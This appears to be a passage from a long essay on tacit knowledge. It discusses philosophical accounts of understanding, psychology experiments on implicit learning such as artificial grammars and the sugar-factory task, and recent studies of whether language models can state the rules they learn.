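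The second half is stronger, but it makes explanation much less demanding. If Dan can explain the oscillator by flipping a switch, then the person with the orrery can explain the motion of Mars by turning a crank, and neither has to state anything.

Khalifa has a stronger case against the example of the student with the pendulum. If the student's sense that the two problems are alike contains the general pattern they share, he tacitly grasps an explanation. If it doesn't, someone who knew the pattern would understand more than he does, and their additional knowledge would be about balls and pendulums.

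In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) argues that accounts based on explanation "over-intellectualise" understanding, because Galileo's argument gives people understanding without giving them an explanation. Khalifa's ideal seems to imply that knowing a good explanation is enough for the highest degree of understanding, but Kelp doubts this, since a student can memorise one. Khalifa anticipates this worry and says that such a student has some understanding, and would have more if he knew further details and better explanations.

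### Hills's six abilities

In "Understanding Why" (2016), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills listed the abilities that someone lacks if they know why something is so only because another person told them, like a student who has memorised an explanation. On her account, a person who understands why something is so can do six things, at least to some degree. It isn't obvious how many of them need language.

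Suppose our lookout has learnt that seedlings freeze on nights when they stand under an open sky. She can't put this into words, but she acts on it.

| Ability | Could the lookout show it without words? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | In part. She could watch a neighbour set out two pans of water, one under an awning, and see that only the other one freezes. |
| Explain it in her own words | No. |
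| Conclude that it will happen, given the reason | Yes. When the clouds part at dusk, she stretches a cloth over the seedlings and leaves the sides open. |
| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Yes. When she wants ice, she puts a shallow pan out in the open on a clear night. |
| Give the right reason, having learnt that it happened | Perhaps. When she finds some seedlings frozen, she looks for a hole in the cloth above them. |
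| Give the right reason in a similar case | Perhaps. When she finds ice in a bucket that she left under the oak, she looks up to see whether the tree has lost its leaves. |

Only the second ability requires language by definition. Whether the last two require it depends on what "giving" a reason means. If it means picking out the right cause from the possible ones, the lookout does this without language, by looking up.

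Hills might reply that we can't tell what the lookout's reason is until she puts it into words. Perhaps she thinks moonlight burns the seedlings, since the cloth blocks moonlight as well as covering them from the open sky. But we can test this without asking her by seeing whether she puts up the cloth on a clear night with no moon. If she leaves it off, she has the wrong reason. Asking her would be quicker, but her answer could mislead us, since people can repeat a reason they don't use.

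The lookout still doesn't know why an open sky makes any difference. Strevens allows for this by saying that understanding comes in degrees, because some explanations are deeper than others and people can grasp them more or less well. The lookout may understand why these seedlings froze and those didn't, but understand very little about why anything freezes at night.

### Changing a representation and foreseeing results

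Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, tries to account for such abilities without mentioning explanation. In his definition, which Kelp quotes, understanding something involves having a mental representation of it that one could change slightly to draw good inferences about the thing or handle it effectively. Someone who has put the orrery away and can picture the Earth overtaking Jupiter instead of Mars would meet this definition, even if she couldn't describe what she pictures.

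How much a person must be able to do to count as understanding something depends on who is judging. A child may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of primary school teachers discussing an exam, but not by those of a committee hiring a professor of geography.

In the first of Kelp's two objections, a woman invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can adapt the story, correct small errors in it and draw conclusions from it. Kelp argues that inventing it doesn't help her understand how elephants evolved, even if it happens to be true. This is a serious problem, because someone may be able to manipulate a representation that has no proper connection with the facts.

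In the second case, a being knows everything but is completely passive, unable to draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate its representations. Kelp thinks it would still understand everything. This objection is less convincing. Ryle denied that a man knows the distance from Oxford to Henley if he can only recite it, and Brandom would ask what makes this being's states beliefs if it can't use them as premises.

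In *Scientific understanding*, the philosopher Henk de Regt identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory, which he treats as a skill and not as knowledge, partly to allow that scientists can gain understanding from idealised or fictional models. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical qualitative consequences without calculating exactly. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see at once that heating it in a sealed tank will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. She needn't be able to say how she knows which features of the picture to attend to.

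This skill may be tacit, but de Regt also requires an explanation. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his condition that a phenomenon is understood scientifically only if there is an explanation of it based on an intelligible theory. The explanation must also fit the evidence and be consistent. The reviewer objects that a just-so story could meet these conditions, and that de Regt never makes clear what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory.

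Kelp and Strevens both think de Regt asks for too much. Kelp says Galileo's argument gives us some understanding, even though it gives us only a constraint on theories of falling. Strevens thinks people can understand the tides even if they lack the imagination or the mathematics to construct an explanation from the physics of gravity. He regards the ability to use a theory as part of understanding the *theory*, which is why a historian can understand the phlogiston theory of combustion even though nobody ever understood combustion through it.

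### An expert who can give no reasons

Suppose a mechanic looks after the irrigation pumps in a valley. She listens to a failing pump for a few seconds and replaces the right part. When a new make of pump arrives, she is soon just as good with it. But she can't say what is wrong with a pump or how she can tell. If she could say, "The seal is leaking," she would have explained why the pump was losing pressure, even if she couldn't say how she could tell.

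Lipton would say that she understands why the pump failed. He gave the similar example of a scientist who learns about causes he can't describe by becoming an expert at using a complicated machine. Strevens would ask whether she grasps how the worn part leads to the loss of pressure. She might only have learnt that a certain whine means a certain part needs replacing, which would make her more like a chicken-sexer than an engineer. Her success with the new pumps suggests that she grasps more than this, unless they whine in the same way as the old ones.

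Khalifa would say that she has some understanding, and that a mechanic who had all her knowledge and could also explain the fault would have more. An engineer who can explain pumps doesn't necessarily understand them better than she does, since the engineer might listen to the same pump and replace the wrong part. On Hills's account, she completely lacks one of the six abilities, so she has at best a partial understanding.

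For Wilkenfeld, it matters whether she has a representation of the pump that she could adapt, and a memorised list of sounds and remedies wouldn't be enough. De Regt would presumably admire her skill but deny that she has scientific understanding, because she doesn't use a theory. Kelp thinks we can truly say that someone understands a thing if they know enough about it to do the task at issue. So a farmer with a dry field could be right to say that she understands pumps, while a college hiring someone to teach the subject could be right to say that she doesn't.

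The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that we credit one another with understanding for what our knowledge lets us do, and that this knowledge may be tacit or explicit. One sign of understanding is being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The mechanic could answer some of these with her hands. If someone pointed to a valve and mimed closing it halfway, she could put her finger on the pressure gauge where she expected the needle to settle. A mechanic who knew only which sound goes with which part would have to guess.

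## Do people learn regularities they cannot state?

The mechanic and the lookout are imaginary, but since the 1960s psychologists have tried to create real cases like theirs in the laboratory. They give someone a task with a hidden rule, let her practise until she improves, and then test what she can say about the rule. If she has improved without intending to learn the rule or being aware of it, they call this implicit learning.

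### Strings of letters

The American psychologist Arthur Reber began this research in the late 1960s with artificial grammars. Such a grammar is like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter. A person produces a "grammatical" string by entering the map, writing down the letter of every street she takes, and leaving by an exit. Which letters can come next depends on the junction she has reached. *Implicit Learning* gives examples from a grammar that Reber and a colleague used in 1978. VXV, VXRR and MTTVRXRRM are grammatical, but MTTRRXRRM is not, though it differs from the last of these by only one letter.

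Reber's participants memorised grammatical strings that looked arbitrary to them. He then told them that the strings followed complex rules and asked them to sort new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. In experiments like this, people usually sort about 65% correctly, when guessing would give 50%, but they can't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the grammar from the examples.

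Two findings reported in Augusto's survey *Unconscious knowledge* (2011) seem to support him. People keep part of their advantage when the experimenter replaces all the letters but keeps the grammar. Patients with amnesia also learn the grammars about as well as other people. The amnesia result suggests that people can judge a string without deliberately recalling the ones they studied, but it doesn't show that the patients were unaware of what made a string look right.

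### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used tasks in which people had to control a system simulated on a computer. The best known is a sugar factory. On each turn, the participant hires between 100 and 1,200 workers, in steps of 100, and the computer shows how much sugar the factory has made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. Her job is to keep production at 9,000 tons. The computer uses a formula that she never sees, with workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons:

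*output* = 2 × *workers* − *previous output* + *error*

On about two turns in three, the error raises or lowers the output by 1,000 tons. If the formula gives a result outside the permitted range, the output stays at the nearest limit.

Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons, the participant hires 800 workers, and there is no error. The output is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons, which is a little too high. If she keeps 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and production will alternate between these two figures until an error disturbs it. Hiring 900 workers after the 10,000 tons would be better, because it would give her 8,000. The best policy is to choose a number halfway between the last output and the target, which means hiring more workers after a high output and fewer after a low one. Even this can't take her from 6,000 tons to exactly 9,000 unless an error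 makes up the difference, since it would require 750 workers. The experimenters therefore count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as a success.

After the task, participants answered written questions about the system. In one question, they were given a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and had to say what would happen if the next workforce were 900. (The factory would make 12,000 tons.) Practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also talked aloud as they worked, although talking aloud without instruction had no effect on either.

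The effect of combining the two suggests that people can use what they have been told if something makes them apply it on each turn. Those who only had the instruction were like Ryle's stupid chess player, who has memorised maxims but doesn't apply them when he plays.

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems well tended to answer questions about them worse than people who controlled them badly. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offer a simpler explanation than the one this seems to suggest, that two kinds of learning interfere with each other. The factory has 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, and a good controller sees fewer of them than a bad one because she stays close to the target. The questions cover the whole range, so she may answer them badly because she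 has never seen the situations they describe.

Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students. In the second block of 30 turns, students who were on target more often had seen fewer combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). In a second experiment, with 81 students, those given a new target in each block saw more combinations than those whose target stayed the same (about 40 compared with 31) but answered fewer questions correctly (about 8 out of 24 compared with nearly 10). The range of a person's experience therefore can't fully explain what they can report.

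Later work on the factory makes more modest claims than the original experiments seemed to justify. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, concluded that people have conscious access to what they learn about the factory, and found little evidence of a strong separation between what they can do and what they can report. Sævland and Norman (2016), in *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, had 66 people run the factory online and say on each turn how confident they were of hitting the target. They describe what people learnt as "not fully conscious", which allows that some of it was conscious.

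### Ways of testing awareness

Asking people to describe a regularity is the most obvious test of whether they are aware of it, but it can mislead. They may keep quiet about a hunch because they aren't sure of it, or lack the words for it. They may also confidently give the wrong explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did. Psychologists have therefore looked for tests that don't require a description.

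Under the guessing criterion, a person's knowledge counts as unconscious if she does better than chance when she says she is guessing. Augusto cites an experiment with artificial grammars in which people were right 65% of the time when they said they were literally guessing.

The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose the lookout rates her confidence every time she calls "vek". If she is usually right but no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, she can't tell when she knows. In the experiment that Augusto quotes, confidence and accuracy were not significantly related.

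Another method is to ask people to withhold what they know. We could ask the lookout to call "vek" only when the air is *not* cooling quickly. If she is aware of what she responds to, she should be able to do this. If she still calls when it cools quickly, something she can't control is guiding her. Psychologists call this the process dissociation procedure. They estimate how much conscious knowledge someone has by comparing her choices when she is told to use what she knows with her choices when she is told to withhold it.

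### An artificial language with embedded clauses

Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, combined several of these tests in an experiment with 161 students in Beijing. They tested whether people could unconsciously learn a grammar more like that of a real language, in which one clause can sit inside another. In "The dog who chased the cat who was hiding barked", for example, "barked" goes with "dog", although several words separate them.

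The experiment used a language of nine meaningless syllables, such as "piu" and "bam". Four acted as nouns, four as verbs, and one as the word "who". About half of the students listened to 168 sentences while counting the words, and the others heard sentences with the words in random order. They all then heard 66 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and chose the one that sounded more familiar. They rated their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. In a second round, they had to choose the *less* familiar sentence.

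When trained students said they were guessing, they chose the grammatical sentence 60% of the time, compared with 50% for untrained students. Their score rose to 66% when they had some confidence, so they had some awareness of what they knew. They also outscored untrained students, 65% to 53%, on errors that separated words which belonged together across an embedded clause.

In the second round, the trained students were supposed to avoid the grammatical sentences. They chose these slightly less often than before, but still more often than the untrained students did. Some may have forgotten the new instruction, since this round always came last, although earlier research had found that the order made no difference.

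Finally, the students heard three words at a time and tried to pick the two that belonged to the same class, such as nouns. The trained students succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Their judgements of whole sentences seemed to depend on these classes, but they couldn't sort the words into them.

Rohrmeier and colleagues checked statistically whether the students were relying on familiar pairs and triples of words, or on patterns of repetition. After allowing for these, they found that the students were still sensitive to the distant errors. They admit that this doesn't prove the students had learnt a rule for putting clauses inside clauses, because people could represent any limited set of sentences in a simpler way.

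### Knowing something other than the rule

In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that most evidence for unconscious learning came from asking people about the wrong thing. To show that someone is unaware of what guides her responses, an experimenter has to ask about the information she actually uses, which may not be the rule the experimenter had in mind. A person who can't state Reber's grammar may have been using something much simpler, such as familiar fragments of the strings. The test must also be sensitive enough to detect whatever she consciously knows.

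The string MTTRRXRRM shows how this could work. It contains the pair TR, which appears in none of the three grammatical strings above, though each of its other pairs appears in at least one of them. Someone who noticed that she had never seen T followed by R could reject the string without knowing the grammar. If the experimenter then asked her for the rules, she would truthfully say she didn't know them.

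Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested this explanation by giving some participants whole grammatical strings to study and others only a list of the letter pairs in them. The two groups judged new strings equally well. In a further experiment, they measured which pairs people could consciously recognise, and this knowledge seemed enough to explain people's judgements. According to Augusto, Don Dulany and his colleagues had already argued that Reber's participants consciously learnt their own rules, which overlapped with Reber's.

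A simple model that stores only pairs and triples of letters can judge strings written in a new set of letters better than people can, so people's success at this task doesn't prove Reber right either.

The same criticism applies to the sugar factory. A participant may know to hire more people after a good turn and fewer after a bad one. She could say this if asked how she chose the workforce, and still be unable to predict what 900 workers would produce in an unfamiliar situation.

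If Perruchet and Pacteau are right, Reber's participants tracked grammaticality but tacitly knew little or nothing of the grammar. By Davies's standard, they would be more like the box that uses a table than the one that subtracts. The nonsense-language experiment is harder to explain this way, because Rohrmeier and colleagues took fragments into account and asked people about their own judgements instead of the rules.

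### Too few people and too few questions

To show that learning is unconscious, experimenters usually need people to do no better than chance on a test of awareness. A test with few participants or few trials can easily produce this result even if people are partly aware. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) examined how often this had happened in research on visual search.

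In the reviewed experiments, people look for a letter T among Ls. Some displays are repeated without the participants being told, and people gradually find the T faster in these than in new displays. The experimenter then shows them old and new displays and asks which they have seen before, or hides the T and asks them to guess where it was. If they do no better than chance, the experimenter concludes that they learnt the displays unconsciously.

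Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 statistical analyses of such tests from 73 studies. In 78.5% of them, people did not differ significantly from chance. But 21.5% of the results were significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by accident if people were always unaware. In the 96 cases with enough information to calculate an effect size, people did better than chance by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). Even after the researchers removed all the individually significant results, an effect of 0.16 remained.

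The median test had 16 participants. If the true effect is 0.31, a study of that size has about a 21% chance of detecting it, which is almost exactly how often these studies found awareness. A study would need 84 participants to have an 80% chance with the usual statistical test. A preference among journals for positive results is unlikely to explain the figures, because studies with longer tests were more likely to find awareness, and studies with more participants showed signs of the same trend.

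A defender of unconscious learning could argue that such slight awareness cannot explain the effect on people's speed, which is much larger, usually more than one standard deviation. Vadillo and colleagues reply that experimenters measure speed over hundreds of searches, but awareness over perhaps 24 questions. They simulated people who recognised just two of twelve repeated displays and guessed about the rest. Although these simulated people were fully aware of what they had learnt, the effect on the awareness test was only 0.44.

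Their own data also give the defender some support. They calculated how strongly each result favoured awareness or its absence, and most results favoured absence. But none of those did so strongly, while some of the others strongly favoured awareness.

Another reply concerns the meaning of "aware". Augusto distinguishes a subjective threshold, below which people say they perceive nothing but still answer correctly, from an objective one, below which their answers are no better than chance. Suppose someone picks out the old displays slightly more often than chance while feeling that she is only guessing. Vadillo and colleagues would count this as awareness, but under the guessing criterion it is evidence of unconscious knowledge. Larger samples would give us a better estimate of how often she is right, but wouldn't help us choose between these descriptions.

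### People who only seem unaware

Some researchers try to avoid the problem of weak tests by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance for awareness. If these people still show learning, they seem to have learnt unconsciously. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that this method is unsound because of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme score on one measure to score less extremely on another.

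Because any test contains some error, a participant who vaguely remembers the repeated displays may score poorly on the recognition test by bad luck and be classed as "unaware." The error in the speed measure is separate, so her memory can still make her faster on those displays. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose speed and recognition depended on the same memory, with separate errors for each. On average, the simulated people were 100 milliseconds faster on repeated displays. Those who scored at or below chance on recognition were still about 70 milliseconds faster, although the simulation contained no unconscious memory.

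Shanks lists Lazarus and McCleary among the early users of this kind of selection, so their experiment with shocks and nonsense syllables is weaker evidence for tacit knowing than Polanyi thought.

The guessing criterion has a similar weakness, because it counts only the judgements that people call guesses. A student with a faint but accurate hunch may round her confidence down to 50%. This could explain some of the 60% that Rohrmeier and colleagues found, but it can't explain their second round, in which they counted everybody's choices and the trained students still couldn't avoid the grammatical sentences.

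A study can also fail to find a relation between awareness and performance when one exists. Shanks cites a study that reported a correlation of 0.14 as a sign of unconscious learning, but the data were compatible with any true correlation from −0.42 to 0.62.

I think these criticisms largely refute the idea that people learn a complicated rule while remaining unaware of anything relevant to it. It is more plausible that people sometimes know more than they realize, and that much of what they know is fragments and rules of thumb.

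### Being unaware and lacking the words

A person who fails a questionnaire about a regularity may be unaware of it, or may be aware of it but unable to describe it. Augusto notes that critics of research on unconscious knowledge often make this point about skills such as driving and typing. We can easily attend to what we are doing while driving, even if we find it difficult or impossible to put into words.

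Tests that need no description can help separate the two cases. Suppose two people run the sugar factory equally well, and both say they "just go by feel". Ada can tell whether she has chosen well before the figures appear, and she can miss the target when the experimenter asks her to. Ben is as confident about his failures as about his successes, and he keeps hitting the target when he tries to miss it. Ada seems to be aware of what she is doing but to lack the words for it, like Thornton's man with the raincoat, whereas Ben's difficulty is not a lack of words.

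Berry and Broadbent's main finding doesn't distinguish Ada from Ben, because both would fail to answer written questions. The trained students in Beijing were mostly like Ben, although they had some idea of when they were right.

Sellars requires an observer to recognise the authority of her own reports. Ada could partly meet this condition by saying "Trust me on this one" at the right moments. Ben is more like Brandom's pottery expert, who is reliable but doesn't believe it.

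### Describing what experts do

Someone else may be able to state a regularity that the performer can't, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for the chicken-sexers. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to do this. They used records of online maths lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each record ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil says he has ten left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and rubbing out the three that Mike eats.

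Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a guide with three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues showed 320 of the records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. Its guide had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking questions that lead her to see the mistake, and encouraging her to try again. The researchers also had GPT-4o write one guide without any records and another from the records but limited to three steps.

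In the first experiment, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 new conversations, using one of the guides or none. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies written with the guide from the records averaged 0.25 points higher than those written with the experts' guide, and 0.72 points higher than those written without a guide.

The second experiment used 456 people who had never tutored maths. They studied either a guide or only example conversations, and then wrote replies. Cho and colleagues compared their scores for usefulness and caring with the experts'.

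| Guide that the novices studied | Average points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without the records | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from the records, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from the records, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

With the unrestricted guide, the novices scored about as well as the experts. When the model had to fit what it found into three steps, its guide no longer did better than the experts' guide. The experts' guide also had three steps, so its format may explain some of its disadvantage. It is also a scheme for classifying decisions, with about ten options under two of its headings, which a beginner may not find easy to use.

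The novices improved mainly by writing more caring replies. Their replies were not significantly more useful than those of people who had studied the experts' guide. About 60% of the replies written with the unrestricted guide began with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the guide the model produced without seeing any records.

In a further test, GPT-4o used general advice on correcting students from two university websites. Its replies scored about as well overall as those based on its guide from the records, although the guide produced more useful replies. When the model could draw on all 420 available records, its guide was also better overall than the general advice. This suggests that the model had learnt something specific from the experts' replies. It needed more than a handful of records to do so, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model,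 failed to produce a guide that helped.

A language model did all the scoring, although experienced tutors who rated 40 of the replies ranked them in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.71). A more serious problem is that replies written with the model's guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. If the guide only described what the experts do, we would expect replies that follow it to be about as good as theirs. The guide may combine the experts' habits with information about good teaching that the model already had, or its advice may happen to suit the scoring.

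Cho and colleagues show that an observer can find useful advice in experts' decisions that the experts didn't give when interviewed. They take this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but the experts may have been able to give the advice. "Encourage the student" was already listed as a strategy in their own guide, and few teachers would have trouble explaining why they praise an attempt before correcting it. Some of this knowledge probably belongs to Collins's first category, knowledge that stays tacit because people don't realise what a learner needs to hear.

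We also don't know whether the experts follow the rules that the model wrote. In Quine's terms, the rules may fit the teachers' replies without guiding them. We could test this by convincing a teacher that praising wrong answers makes children careless. If she stopped praising attempts at fractions, word problems and shapes all at once, we could reasonably infer that a single habit had produced all those replies. If she stopped only for the kind of problem she had just discussed, the model would have written one rule to describe several separate habits.

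## Can language models state the rules they have learned to follow?

An experimenter can choose a rule, train a language model until it follows the rule closely, and then ask the model what the rule is. When studying a teacher or a chicken-sexer, the experimenter has to guess what rule, if any, the person's judgements follow.

### Sorting strings of words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this directly on models from 2023 and earlier in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They wrote 29 types of simple rule for sorting strings of five words or digits. Under one rule, a string is true if it contains the word "lizard". Other rules require it to start with a certain word or contain a digit. The model sees a series of strings labelled true or false and has to label a new one.

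To narrow down the rules that could fit the labels, the researchers altered the strings in 15 ways, including changing the case of a word, misspelling it, translating it, putting a space in the middle of it and moving it. If the rule is that a string contains "receive", a string with "recieve" instead should be labeled false. A model that labels the altered strings correctly is probably using something close to the intended rule, although, as with the weather logs, some other rule might still fit.

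The researchers then asked the model for the rule in two ways. In one, it chose between the right rule and a wrong one. In the other, it had to state the rule in its own words, and the researchers counted its answer as correct if it described how the model labelled both ordinary and altered strings, even if it wasn't the rule they had in mind.

In the first experiment, the researchers put 64 labelled strings in the prompt and did not change the models' weights. They scored each model on the three rules it applied best.

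| Model | Ordinary strings labelled correctly | Altered strings labelled correctly | Rule chosen correctly (chance is 50%) | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (a smaller relative of GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 sorted the strings almost equally well, but GPT-4 stated the rule correctly ten times as often. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the two models may not have had the same three best rules.

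GPT-3 could apply only five of the 29 types of rule with more than 90% accuracy, so in a second experiment the researchers fine-tuned it. They kept the ten types on which it then made no mistakes with ordinary strings, and trained it further on altered strings until it scored above 90% on both. When they asked it to state the rule, none of its 200 answers was correct. In the multiple-choice version, it did better than chance on only about half of the ten types. They also trained it on correct statements of nine types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten, and its accuracy exceeded 15% for only one.

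This failure is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems, because every question still came with 32 labelled strings. Sherburn and colleagues found that 16 were enough for a person to work out any rule in the set. GPT-3 therefore failed to state a rule that a person could have inferred from the prompt alone, without knowing anything about its weights.

GPT-3 may not have fully learned the rules. The researchers tested the model on kinds of alteration they had left out of its training, one at a time. For one kind, accuracy stayed above 90% on all ten rules, but it did so on only six rules for inserted spaces and three for added formatting. The model may have learned a rough rule with a separate exception for each kind of alteration, which no short sentence would describe exactly. Even so, we would expect it to give a nearly correct description sometimes in 200 attempts.

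OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, whereas this version of GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference between the two models, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because fine-tuning GPT-3 on explanations helped so little. They didn't test the suggestion, which would require comparing two versions of one model that differ only in this training. Their own fine-tuning used 500 examples of a single narrow task, so its failure is weak evidence of what broad training in following instructions would do.

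### People and models on the same tasks

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task that psychologists had given to people. A made-up adjective such as "wudsy" applies to some objects and not to others, and the objects differ in size, colour and shape. The learner sees a set of up to five objects, decides which are wudsy, finds out the right answers and goes on to the next set. After 25 sets, she has judged about 75 objects.

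The task uses 112 rules. Of these, 34 depend only on an object's own features, as in "circle and not blue". The other 78 depend on how the object compares with the rest of its set, as in "the same colour as another object". Over the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time on the simpler rules, and people were right 93.2% of the time. On the comparative rules, GPT-4 was right 73.7% of the time and people 79.2%.

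Loo and colleagues then had GPT-4 state its rule before it labelled each set. By the end, it had stated the true rule or an equivalent for 15 of the 34 simpler rules and none of the 78 comparative ones. Its statements tended to list cases. For "not circle" it gave "triangle or rectangle", which is equivalent because there are only three shapes. But for "one of the smallest" it listed large objects, medium triangles, and small rectangles or triangles, which fitted only 35% of the labels it had seen.

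GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the labels and the statements come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote down each rule before it labelled the objects, so it could have applied what it had just written. Stating a rule also seemed to lower its accuracy, which fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the comparative ones. If it had already been using the same rules without stating them, it is hard to see why writing them down would lower its accuracy.

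We don't know whether people would have stated more of the rules correctly. The psychologists who ran the original experiment asked participants to describe their rules, but reported only that the descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) scored people's statements of the hidden rules in a text game called Hero's Journey. The player reads accounts of warriors who each defeated a guardian with a particular weapon. She has to work out how a guardian's class and role determine the weapon, then buy the right one, travel to the guardian and fight. In half of the eight tasks, the rule concerns what the player must do rather than what she must buy, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after visiting the shop. The accounts always contain enough information to determine the rule.

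The score for playing is higher when the player needs fewer attempts. If there are five possible weapons, a player who wins at the first attempt scores 1, one who wins at the second scores 0.375, and one who tries all five scores 0. Separately, the player reads the accounts and describes the rule, and a language model grades the description. The scores, averaged over the eight tasks, were as follows.

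| Player | Playing | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Scores for playing and for stating the rule were more closely correlated in people (0.85) than in models (0.54). People usually played well if they found the rule and badly if they missed it, though those who found it wasted some attempts by mistyping names or going to the wrong place. Models could play fairly well without stating anything correct. In one task, where a certain role overrides the general rule about weapons, Gemini scored 0.60 for playing and 0 for stating the rule, while people scored 0.78 and 1.00.

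Gemini may not have known the rule tacitly, since Zheng and colleagues point out that a player can do fairly well by copying. If only a few weapons appear in the accounts, one picked at random from them will often be right. In a task where the guardian's class decides whether role affects the weapon's size or its colour, two of the better models did best when they had read too few accounts to work out the rule. Their scores rose and fell with how often such guesses would be right. In several other tasks, the same models improved until they had just enough accounts to determine the rule and then levelled off, as we would expect if they were learning it.

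The figure for people comes from only seven participants. A correlation of either size is also weak evidence that players use the rules they state, because able players tend to do well on both parts of the test and easy tasks tend to raise both scores.

### Stating a rule as an observer would

In all these experiments, the model could see the examples when it had to state the rule, so a correct answer doesn't show that it had any access to its own processing. It may have read the labelled strings and worked out what they had in common, much as Cho and colleagues' model did with the records of teachers' replies.

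The lookout could do this too. Suppose a visitor has recorded air temperatures in a notebook and marked each time the lookout called "vek". If the lookout learns to read the notebook, she will find that her calls follow quick drops in temperature. She will be right, but anyone else who reads the notebook could learn the same thing.

To test whether a model is just inferring the rule from the examples in its prompt, we could give the same examples to a second model. If the second model states the rule equally well, the first model's success needs no special explanation. A more thorough method is to fine-tune a model on many separate examples, so that it never sees them together, and then ask it for the rule with no examples in the prompt.

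### Finding Paris from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used this method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots*. In one task, each training document gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place called, for example, "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document included that fact. A single distance leaves a circle of possible places on the globe, so the model had to combine several documents to identify the city. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

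They then asked what city this was, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer. When it had to pick a food commonly eaten in City 50337, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

A model inclined to answer "Paris" to any question about a city would sometimes be right by accident. Treutlein and colleagues therefore asked about a different unknown city as well, and the model gave the same answer much less often.

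In another task, the model learned 19 arithmetic functions from individual input-output pairs. One function divides a number by three and rounds down, so the model might learn that 19 gives 6. After training, it could write this function's definition in code. It correctly defined most of the simple functions and, in a further experiment, some with unusual numbers, such as adding 883. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although the training had always put the input first. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

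The remaining tasks had more mixed results:

- In a logic puzzle in which the model had to find the hidden values of variables from sums of them, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80% on average.
- When the training mixed two functions without naming either of them, GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline at picking out the pair, but still did badly.
- When the task was to learn how often a coin lands heads, the models exaggerated. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads more than 90% of the time. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, they all favoured 0.8, although those trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly.

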